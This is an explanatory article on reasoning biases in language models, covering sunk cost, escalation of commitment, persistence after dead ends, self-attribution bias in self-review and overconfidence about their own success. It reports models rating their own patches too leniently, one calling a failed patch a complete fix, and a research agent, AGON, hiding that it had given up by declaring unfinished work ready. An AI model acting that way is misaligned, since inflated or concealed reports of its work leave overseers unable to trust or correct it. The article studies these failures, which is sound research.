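# Reasoning biases of language models when they evaluate plans and their own work

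## What counts as bias when a language model judges a plan or its own work?

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large body of examples. People now use these models to write, and also to judge whether a plan will work, whether to carry on when it runs into trouble, and whether the finished work is correct. These judgments are sometimes wrong, and researchers call the errors that repeatedly lean in the same direction biases. Many names for particular biases, such as the sunk cost effect and escalation of commitment, come from experiments on people.

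Much of the research concerns coding agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as search or a code editor. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes the usual workflow, in which the user says what the program should do and the agent explores the existing code, plans a change and makes it. Often the same model then reviews the change and approves it.

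*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix an error in a login service. The same underlying model wrote the patch (the set of changes to the code) and, in separate sessions, estimated the chance of success three times. Before any code was written, when it could read the program but not run it, the model estimated 72%, because the issue was clear and the error message pointed straight at the problem. Partway through, after reading the record of the work so far, it estimated 78%. When it reviewed the completed patch, it estimated 92% and described the patch as a correct and complete fix, but the patch failed.

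A judgement made before the work determines whether to start, one made during it determines whether to stop or call in a human, and one made after it determines whether to accept the result. These judgements are also open to different errors. Loyalty to past effort can't explain a forecast that is too high before the work starts, because nobody has yet put in any effort or written anything to defend.

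Bias is a systematic shift in a judgement, caused by something that should not matter to it. One failed patch is little evidence of bias in a reviewer who gave it a 92% chance of working, since such forecasts should fail about one time in twelve. The reviewer may have been unlucky, may give a different verdict on another try, or may be unable to tell a good patch from a bad one. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased, one whose reading jumps about is noisy, and one that shows 70 kilos whoever steps on it provides no information.

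Statisticians who study forecasting make the same distinctions. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides a forecast's error into bias and noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) adds a third component, how much information the forecast contains about the outcome, and reports that models with similar overall gains in accuracy achieved them through different combinations of changes in the three. The distinction matters in practice because averaging several verdicts removes much of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, while a reviewer without skill needs better information or a better underlying model.

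### Holding the work fixed

An experimenter can show that an irrelevant feature has changed a verdict by presenting the same item twice, changing only that feature, and comparing the answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) describes 30,000 tests of this kind, covering 30 biases. In its test of anchoring, the pull of a number just mentioned, a marketing manager must decide what share of a budget to give to a new service. One version contains only that question. The other begins with a question about whether the manager intends to give more than, say, 87%. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the answer shifts in the expected direction. Answers of 40% without the 87% question and 60% with it would score 0.33.

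Malberg and colleagues also ran a program that picked its answers at random. Its scores on single tests were on average 0.54 away from zero, further than those of any of the 20 language models. But the scores themselves averaged almost exactly zero, because random positive and negative scores cancel out over many tests.

When a model judges a plan or a piece of work, the irrelevant feature is usually who wrote it, what somebody has spent on it, or what somebody said about it earlier. In the classic study of spending, *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put 10 million dollars into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the money anyway. Other students read that the company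 had spent nothing so far and could put its last million dollars into such a plane, against the same rival, and only 10 of 60 said they would do it. This is the sunk cost effect, in which people are more willing to continue because of resources they have already spent and cannot get back.

It is difficult to change only one thing between two versions of a question. Arkes and Blumer saw that a one-million-dollar plane might sound shoddier than a ten-million-dollar one, so they repeated the second version with 10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. The match is still imperfect, because the half-abandoned project offered a ten-million-dollar plane for one million more, and neither comparison did. Their theatre experiment is cleaner. They gave discounts to random buyers of a season ticket, so everybody held the same ticket and differed only in the price they had paid. Full-price buyers used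 4.11 tickets each over the first half of the season, against about 3.3 for those with a discount, but the difference disappeared in the second half.

Sometimes the supposedly irrelevant feature is real evidence. In an example Arkes and Blumer discuss, the longer someone has waited for a bus, the sooner it is likely to come, so continuing to wait need not be a mistake. Authorship can also be evidence, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoid this problem by comparing models' ratings of the same action. They find that models rate it more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

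A conversation can present an action as the model's own. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its own earlier messages. The conversation is divided into turns, which alternate between the user's messages and the model's replies. An experimenter can put a patch in the user's turn, as material for review, or in an earlier model turn, as something the model has already written. Khullar and colleagues compare a model that writes and rates a patch within one reply, a model that rates a patch from its previous turn, and a model that receives the patch in a user message in a new context and rates it there.

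That last arrangement is a fresh context, meaning a new session that contains the work but not the conversation that produced it. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the difference. A user can ask the agent to review a change in the same session where it made the change, with all its earlier explanations still in the context. Alternatively, the user can save the changed lines to a file and give a new session only that file and the review instructions. Both sessions may use the same model.

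Judging is on-policy when the model judges work it has just produced, and off-policy when the work comes from another model, a human or a stock of test items. The work's actual origin and its presentation can vary separately, because an experimenter can paste someone else's patch into the model's own earlier turn. Ready-made items are convenient because every model judges exactly the same thing. But an agent that checks its own code is judging on-policy, and ready-made items will not reveal an error that depends on the model having actually written the work. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having the model write the patch, saving a copy, and having the model rate that copy again in a fresh context.

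### Measuring confidence against outcomes

Two different verdicts on the same patch cannot both be right, but comparing them does not show which is wrong. For that, the experimenter needs outcomes, such as whether the patch passes its tests. Outcomes also allow the experimenter to measure overconfidence, which is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Calling overconfidence a bias uses the word a little more loosely, because a positive difference shows that the estimates are too high on average but does not identify the irrelevant factor that raised them.

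Calibration is the stricter requirement that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the patches given a 70% chance of working should work. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands and averages the gaps between each band's average estimate and its success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher scores than failures, whatever the general level of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

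An invented set of six predictions about whether a fix will work shows how these can differ. Three of the six fixes work. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

| Fix | Outcome | Original estimate | Every estimate 30 points lower | Successes 10 points lower, failures 50 points lower |
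|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works | 95% | 65% | 85% |
| B | fails | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| C | works | 85% | 55% | 75% |
| D | works | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| E | fails | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| F | fails | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Average estimate** | 50% work | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher estimate. There are nine pairs here, and the original estimates put the success higher in seven of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. In the other two, fix B is rated above C and D. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate removes the overconfidence and improves the Brier score, but it requires no information about the patches and leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. In the last column the average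 falls by the same amount, but the failures fall further than the successes, so every success now ranks above every failure. Kaddour and colleagues use this comparison to find out whether a change in a reviewer's instructions has made it better at telling successes from failures or has only lowered its estimates.

Neither number is enough alone. A reviewer that answered 50% to all six would show no overconfidence but would be useless for choosing among them. One that gave 10% to each success and 90% to each failure would also have an average gap of zero, but its calibration would be terrible.

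People's predictions show the same separation between bias and other error. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The researchers also asked for a prediction that assumed everything went as badly as it could. Their average rose to 48.6 days, which removed most of the underestimate, but individual predictions were still typically off by about 23 days and the correlation was no higher. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for this confidence that one's own project will run to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The fallacy seems to be specific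 to one's own projects, since observers in a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues overestimated how long other people would take.

### Names borrowed from psychology

Escalation of commitment goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played out an investment decision. Students who felt responsible for an earlier choice that had gone badly put more money into it than students whose earlier choice had gone well. Escalation differs from the sunk cost effect in its emphasis on responsibility. When Arkes and Blumer retold the airline story about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish the plane. That is a smaller share than among those who imagined themselves as president, but past spending evidently influences even people who did not choose it.

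Staw's result has not replicated well. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. These findings are weak grounds for arguing that models must escalate because they learned from people who do.

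Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance is the usual source for the idea that people come to approve of what they have done. Festinger held that conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, and that people relieve the discomfort by changing an attitude to fit their behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees shifted their attitude more than students who wrote on a neutral topic. But those who were free to refuse shifted no more than those who had no choice, contrary to the theory's prediction. Arkes and Blumer thought dissonance added little to the understanding of sunk costs, since nobody comes to enjoy a floundering investment. They thought people keep investing because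 they do not want to appear wasteful.

The causes of these biases are disputed even in people, so we can't infer the cause of a model's bias from the name it shares with a human one. A model might continue a failing plan because its training text is full of people who did so, or because a text that has argued for a plan for several pages is most likely to keep arguing for it. Neither explanation requires a wish to avoid waste. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 biases in two fairly small models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Such models are pretrained on a huge body of general text, then finetuned on examples of instructions and answers. The researchers swapped the finetuning data between the two and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data.

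So the biases came mainly from the first stage of training, but this doesn't show what in that text produced them. Biases with the same name can also have different effects in different models. In a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, the finetuned versions of the two models scored −0.32 and 0.50, significant shifts in opposite directions.

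## Do models stick with a failing plan because of what has already been spent on it?

Suppose an agent has spent an hour trying to repair a program in one way, and the program still does not work. The agent can carry on or try something else. The standard rule in economics is to count only future costs and benefits, because the hour is gone under either choice. If carrying on will return 6 dollars and the alternative will return 10 for the same further effort, the alternative is better by 4 dollars, however long the agent has already worked on the current plan.

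*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay reviewing research on people and animals, accepts this arithmetic but disputes how often real decisions fit it. One reason is that past effort can show how likely further effort is to succeed. The essay quotes a 2007 analysis by McAfee and colleagues, who conclude that the size of a past investment is irrelevant only when the chance of success at the next step never changes.

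Past failures can be a reason to continue or a reason to stop, as two invented examples show. Suppose an error is equally likely to be in any of ten files, and checking a file takes an hour. The chance of finding the error in the first hour is 1 in 10. After eight files without success, the chance of finding it in the next hour is 1 in 2, so the eight failed checks are a good reason to continue. Now suppose an agent keeps rerunning an installation that, with equal probability, either can never work or works half the time. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the installation can work at all has dropped to 1 in 9, and the next attempt has only a 1 in 18 chance of success, so the failures are a good reason to stop. The textbook rule of ignoring past effort applies without adjustment only when past attempts give no information about future ones,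 as when someone is waiting to roll a six.

Switching can also take a lot of work. An agent that drops a half-finished change has to undo it, read other files and work out a new approach. The more work this takes, the less often the agent should switch, so persistence alone is not evidence of bias. A good experiment varies only the effort already put into the plan, while keeping the prospects of continuing and switching the same.

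Maestripieri and Alleva tested this in mice in 1991, in an experiment the essay describes. Some mothers had raised eight pups for eight days, and others had raised four. The experimenters removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before putting a strange male in with the mother. The mothers whose litters were reduced had put about twice as much energy into their young as the mothers who had four pups from the start, but they defended them no harder. Mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either group. How hard the mothers fought depended on how many pups they still had, with no visible effect of past effort.

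An early test of escalation of commitment in language models, one of 30 bias tests by Malberg and colleagues (2024), varied who was responsible for a decision and left out spending. The model read about a past decision and evidence that it should have gone the other way, then chose on a scale from 0% to 100% how far it intended to change the decision. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. GPT-4o, then among the most capable models, scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model stuck more closely to the decision when told it was its own. It scored 0.60 for anchoring. The escalation score is small, and GPT-4o had only been told that it made the decision.

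### An investment decision in four versions

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment decision to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran the task 6,500 times across four studies, giving the model a different role in each.

In Study 1, o4-mini acts as a finance executive at a company with falling profits. It reads ten years of figures and puts $10 million of research money into one of two divisions. It then learns how that division did over the next five years and splits another $20 million between the two. In the comparison version, a predecessor made the first choice and o4-mini makes only the second. Each average in the table comes from 500 runs.

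| Who made the first choice | Given to that division after bad results | Given to that division after good results |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division slightly less money when it had chosen that division itself, which is the opposite of what escalation of commitment predicts. After good results, it made no significant difference who had chosen the division. In every condition, the model gave most of the money to the division with better prospects.

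Barkett and colleagues contrast this with how people behave in the same task, but the human effect has replicated poorly, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks. The half-million-dollar difference is also hard to interpret. When o4-mini had made the first choice, the prompt also said that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. The prompt for the newly hired executive had no such warning, so the difference may come from scrutiny rather than from having made the first choice. The model may also have recognised the test, since the scenario dates the two investments to 1967 and 1972 and Staw's experiment is one of the best known in management research.

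In Study 2, the model acts as an adviser. A vice president has already invested in one division and proposes to put the next 20 million dollars either into that division or into the other one. Barkett and colleagues report that o4-mini "supported escalation" in 26% of the 2,000 runs. That figure is misleading because it counts every approval of the vice president's plan, including approvals of plans to switch divisions.

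| Results so far | Vice president's plan | Runs in which o4-mini approved |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 28 of 500 |
| Good | Switch to the other division | 429 of 500 |
| Bad | Reinvest in the same division | 0 of 500 |
| Bad | Switch to the other division | 63 of 500 |

Only the third row tests escalation. There, o4-mini approved none of the plans, but it also rejected most plans to leave the failing division (last row), so its rejections are weak evidence that it resists escalation. It may have objected to putting all the money in one place, or to nearly anything a vice president with bad results proposed. Its approval of switching after good results is even odder, since that means abandoning a division that is recovering. This pattern makes it hard to know what approval measured.

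In Study 3, two instances of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. When they were peers who decided jointly, they escalated their commitment in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%), compared with 46.2% of runs when one was the vice president and the other an assistant. If discussion between equals makes models keep investing in failing plans, that would be a serious problem, because developers often have several agents discuss a decision in the hope that they will correct each other.

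However, Barkett and colleagues do not define what counted as escalation in this study. Their table also lists the average share of money that went to the consumer products division as 0.462 and 0.992, the same numbers as the escalation rates. These can't both be correct shares, because they would average about 0.73 over the 500 runs, and the reported overall share is 0.487. The pairs tended to concentrate the money in one division, with an average gap of 12.7 million dollars between the two, but this does not show that they favored the failing one. The study also has no escalation rate for a lone investor on the same measure, so it can't show that discussion raised the rate.

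In Study 4, o4-mini again works alone, this time as a vice president of finance who has championed one division for over twenty years. That division is declining while a rival division gains. The vice president's stock options depend on the declining division, their job and reputation are at risk, they are going through a divorce, and they have a child's college fees to pay. The model is prompted to divide 50 million dollars as a leader confronting sunk costs and a long-term professional identity. On average it gave 68.95% to the declining division, and in 97.45% of runs it gave at least 60%.

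This study has no control. Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, but nothing suggests that o4-mini would have split the money evenly without the biography. The study needs a comparison in which the executive has no history with either division. The stock options also give the character a selfish reason, unrelated to the past, to support the division. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* makes a similar point about Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after it had become a commercial disaster. Continuing was a waste for the two countries but often benefited the politicians and officials who had to decide. A model playing an executive with such interests may favor the division because that executive would.

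Even the figure of 2,000 runs overstates the evidence, because the runs were not 2,000 separate deliberations. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the runs answered either 64.61% or 83.60%.

### Ten steps into a dead end

The investment decision differs from most of what agents do because it involves no work, only a description of money that somebody spent. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of unproductive work makes an agent continue with the same approach. They generated small collections of short documents about invented people and organisations so that models could not answer from memory. They gave an agent one tool to search the collection and another to open a document.

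In one of these worlds, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, which Dagny Hollman led. Hollman left the observatory in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate, and Cobalt Laboratories was established there that year with Hollman as founding director. Another trail leads from the organising committee through a person named Ilsa Kalvane to a company named Meridian Analytics, but it has no connection to the answer.

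Before the agent begins, Xiao and Yu write ten searches and their results into its context as tool calls it has already made. All ten follow the dead-end trail. The agent then reads an instruction to continue from where it left off and answer the question. It can make 12 tool calls of its own, and the ten invented ones don't count toward that limit. A run counts as a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returns mostly documents from the productive trail.

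A long history might reduce switching simply because models handle long contexts less well. Xiao and Yu therefore wrote a neutral history for comparison, which also has ten searches with three results each and is within 5% of the same length. Its searches return unrelated documents from the same world. The total loss of switching then divides into two parts:

(no history − dead end) = (no history − neutral) + (neutral − dead end)

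Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched 100% of the time with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13 points come from having any history of that length, and the other 63.5 come from what the dead-end history contains.

The other models lost far less. They lost nothing with the neutral history, so their whole loss was due to the dead end.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Loss specific to the dead end (95% interval) |
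|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 points (55.3 to 70.1) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
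| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

This is the best evidence so far that past work can hold a model back. Eight of nine models, each tested on about 200 worlds, show the effect, and the comparison rules out length alone as the cause. The effect is small in most of them, amounting to seven worlds out of 197 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Greater capability does not reliably remove it, since Opus 5 lost about twice as much as Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company.

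It is less clear that these models were persisting with a failing plan. The dead-end trail ends at a company, which looks like an answer because the question asks for an organisation, while the neutral history mentions no candidate. Under the definition, an agent has not switched if it reads the ten steps and immediately answers "Meridian Analytics", or if it uses all 12 calls on the organising committee. Only the second agent has stuck with a failing plan; the first has stopped too early. Xiao and Yu also found that a wrong answer suggested by the user redirected some models' searches, so a misleading lead could plausibly do the same even if no effort has gone into following it.

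Another, exploratory version of the experiment gives some support to early stopping as an explanation for Qwen3-Next. Instead of giving the agent an invented history, the researchers had it do the unproductive work itself. They rigged the results of its first five searches to favour the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. Qwen3-Next finished before reaching a normal search in 175 of 200 runs, so it had no fair chance to find the right trail in those runs. It switched in 24 of the other 25. Opus 5 reached a normal search in all but one run and then switched 85% of the time, about as often as after the invented history. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 76 of 196 runs and switched in just under half of those 76, compared with 93% after the invented history.

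These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the five rigged searches used up part of the 12 calls, the runs that continued past them may have been unusual, and there was no neutral version. Still, the differences for Qwen3-Next and Haiku 4.5 are large and go in opposite directions, so how a model responds to an invented history may be a poor predictor of what it does after its own failures.

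### Whose work was it?

If models stay on a path to justify their earlier choices, they should be more reluctant to abandon work they regard as their own than somebody else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by summarizing the ten dead-end steps, with one line for each search and what it found. In one version, the summary follows the words "Here is the work you have done so far on this question". In the other, the agent reads that the same summary is a previous assistant's notes on the question.

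None of the ten models showed a reliable difference between how often it switched after its own work and after somebody else's. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points either way. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after somebody else's work, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

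This result counts against escalation of commitment in Staw's sense, where people persist because they feel responsible for the earlier choice. It is weaker evidence against a sunk cost effect, because people also want to finish projects that others have paid for, as Arkes and Blumer found with the airline. The test may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. The difference was exactly zero for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as it would be if they switched in every world under both descriptions. A label on a summary is also a weak form of ownership, because the agent did not make those searches and they did not appear in its context as its own tool calls.

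### Persisting too long and giving up too soon

Another way to study persistence is to work out the best moment to abandon a goal and measure how long a player continues past it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, did this with a fishing game that other researchers had designed for people. The player earns a point for each net filled with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). Each turn, the game offers some number of each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, but switching to another loses what is already in it. The numbers offered drift and sometimes jump, so giving up a half-full net can be the better choice.

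The contents of the net are not strictly a sunk cost, because they reduce what the player still has to catch. To account for this, the researchers use a model that calculates, over possible future turns, how much better it would be to leave than to stay. They then find the player's indifference point, which is the advantage of leaving at which the player is equally likely to leave or stay. For a perfect player this is 0. A positive value means that leaving has to be clearly better before the player will do it.

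| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 persisted more than people did and filled fewer nets as a result, though when it switched animals, it picked the best alternative about as reliably as they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were not distinguishable from people in their persistence. Centaur, a model finetuned on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices, switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it hardly ever switched. It never did so in 30 of 40 runs, and did so once in each of the other ten. These models are from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the study's main experiment, so newer models with more time to think may do better.

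The game shows that a model can stay too long, but it can't show that the model stays because of the animals already caught. A player that repeats its last choice out of habit, or that doesn't compare the offers, also gets a high indifference point.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the study's main experiment makes habit a serious possibility. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses one of six potions to brew and guesses its recipe. Each potion has at most 24 possible recipes, so it makes sense to stay with one potion while ruling them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, against 54% for people, and the one it chose most was always first on the list. But in at least half of its runs it never found a working recipe, so it can't have been ruling recipes out. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the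 structure the same, its success rate rose from 7% to 45% because it tested possible solutions better, but it repeated its choice of goal just as often. GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, also tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked.

Developers also report the opposite problem. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models develop research ideas, run experiments and write papers with little human involvement. They list "premature abandonment" among its failures. When a first experiment gives a negative result, the system concludes that the idea is infeasible and stops, even though a mistake in the code is a more likely explanation. Sometimes the system conceals that it has given up by declaring the project ready to write up while key experiments are unfinished. But the same list includes "exploration refusal",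 in which the system gets mediocre results and continues with the same algorithm and settings round after round until a human orders it to try something else.

Sun and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurred, and their explanation, that models lack motivation, mostly restates the observation. The report is useful because both failures occurred in one system. A general reluctance to waste past effort would explain the endless repetition but not quitting after one attempt.

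Misjudging how much evidence a failure provides could explain both giving up too early and persisting too long. Suppose that half of all research ideas are sound, that even a sound idea fails in nine experiments out of ten because of bugs and poor settings, and that an unsound one always fails. One failure then lowers the chance that the idea is sound only from 50% to 47%, while twenty failures lower it to 11%. A researcher who gives up after one failure has therefore overreacted, and one who carries on unchanged after twenty has reacted too little. Someone who doesn't know how often first attempts fail can easily make both mistakes, even without any attachment to past effort.

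### Is "sunk cost" the right name?

None of these experiments establishes that models continue with a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it. In the one part of Barkett and colleagues' work with a proper comparison, o4-mini moved its money out of the failing division. Molinaro and colleagues show that some models stay too long, but don't isolate the reason. Xiao and Yu show that a dead-end history reduces switching, but that history contains a false lead as well as effort, and it already had a large effect on Qwen3-Next after two steps, when little effort had been spent. An agent may also continue because it wrongly expects the plan to succeed, a forecasting error that would be just as bad if it had spent nothing so far.

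Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment varied only the ticket price, and a similar design could separate these explanations. An experimenter could give agents the same ten dead-end searches and the same remaining budget, but tell one agent that each search cost a cent and another that each cost 50 dollars. If agents switched less after the expensive searches, the effect could fairly be called a sunk cost effect. For now, "persistence after a dead end" more accurately describes what Xiao and Yu measured.

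The name given to this behavior affects which fix a developer would try. Telling an agent to ignore sunk costs addresses a reluctance to waste effort, but it may do little if the agent has mistaken a false lead for the answer. Removing the dead-end history would deal with either cause, since all nine models switched in every world when they started without that history. However, the agent would then no longer know which paths it had already tried.

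## Do models overestimate the chance that they will succeed?

An agent may continue with a failing plan because it is too optimistic, and this optimism can take several forms. The agent can overestimate its own chance of success, which is overconfidence. It can overestimate the chance of good outcomes in general, such as a stranger passing an exam. It can also underestimate how long work will take, as people do in the planning fallacy. Most models overestimate their own chance of success. The evidence that they overestimate the chance of good outcomes in general is weaker than it looks, and unlike people, they tend to overestimate how long work will take.

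### Predictions before any work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The model read each problem and, without solving it, estimated the percentage chance that it could solve it. In a separate session it wrote a solution, which the researchers checked with the benchmark's tests. They switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models write before their visible reply, because a model could have solved the problem there before giving its estimate.

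Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at this. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so getting better at programming did not reliably make a model better at predicting its own results.

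Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) made the same measurement with newer models on longer tasks, in which an agent works at a computer's command line. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device.

| Model | Solved, easier set | Overconfidence | Solved, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
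| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Qwen3.5-9B expected to solve about 80% of the easier tasks but solved 42%. On one task about token authentication, it and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved that task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so their estimates may have reflected the task rather than their own abilities. Some agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, a wider gap than Qwen3.5-9B's on the easier tasks.

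GLM-5.2's smaller gap is less impressive than it looks. It solved 73% of its tasks, so it could overestimate its success rate by at most 27 points. Its overestimate was about half that maximum, and Tmax-9B's was about half of its own 45-point maximum. GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21 against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But it would have done slightly better, scoring 0.20 or lower, by predicting its average success rate of 73% for every task.

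Some of this overconfidence may come from misjudging the tests. Hidden tests can require details that the task description leaves open, and a forecast that doesn't account for this will be too high, no matter who writes the code. Asking each model to forecast another model's results on the same tasks would help separate this error from overestimation of its own ability.

### What overconfidence costs

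In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined each contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned a dollar for a correct solution or lost a dollar for a wrong one. All earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context.

With a chance of success p, the expected profit from accepting is

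p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is above one half, so a model should accept only those contracts to maximise profit. The researchers took 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems, so that half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting everything or declining everything therefore earns nothing on average. A model that predicted perfectly which problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

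Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on every contract, but its real chance is 0.5. It accepts them all because its estimate implies an average gain of 60 cents per contract. That would be the right decision if the estimate were correct, but the model earns nothing on average. If its real chance were 0.4, it would lose an average of 20 cents per contract. A higher penalty makes the same overestimate more expensive. If failure cost two dollars, a contract would be worth accepting only if the chance of success were above two thirds. The model would still accept, with an estimated gain of 40 cents, but at a real chance of 0.5 it would lose 50 cents on average.

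GPT-4.1 behaved much like this imaginary model. Its predicted success rate barely changed over the nine contracts and its profit stayed near zero, although it was instructed to treat each failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from failure. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than all of them. Even the models that learned were still overconfident and predicted success on more than half of the contracts after failing half of the earlier ones.

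The models that improved became only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Their profit came mostly from accepting fewer contracts. Suppose, for example, that a model estimates a 90% chance of success on every solvable problem and 75% on every unsolvable one. It accepts them all and earns nothing. If it lowers every estimate by 30 points, it accepts only the solvable ones and earns the maximum. When decisions depend on a fixed threshold, an equal cut to every estimate can therefore raise profit a lot without changing the AUROC.

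Sonnet 3.5's stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. To measure it, they found the stated chance that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones at each level of accumulated profit. If this threshold is above 50%, the model gives more weight to losing a dollar than to gaining one. At a threshold of 70%, for example, a lost dollar counts 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as much as a gained one. All of the models were risk-averse by this measure. Risk aversion is also an error for a model told to maximise profit, but it partly offset the overconfidence.

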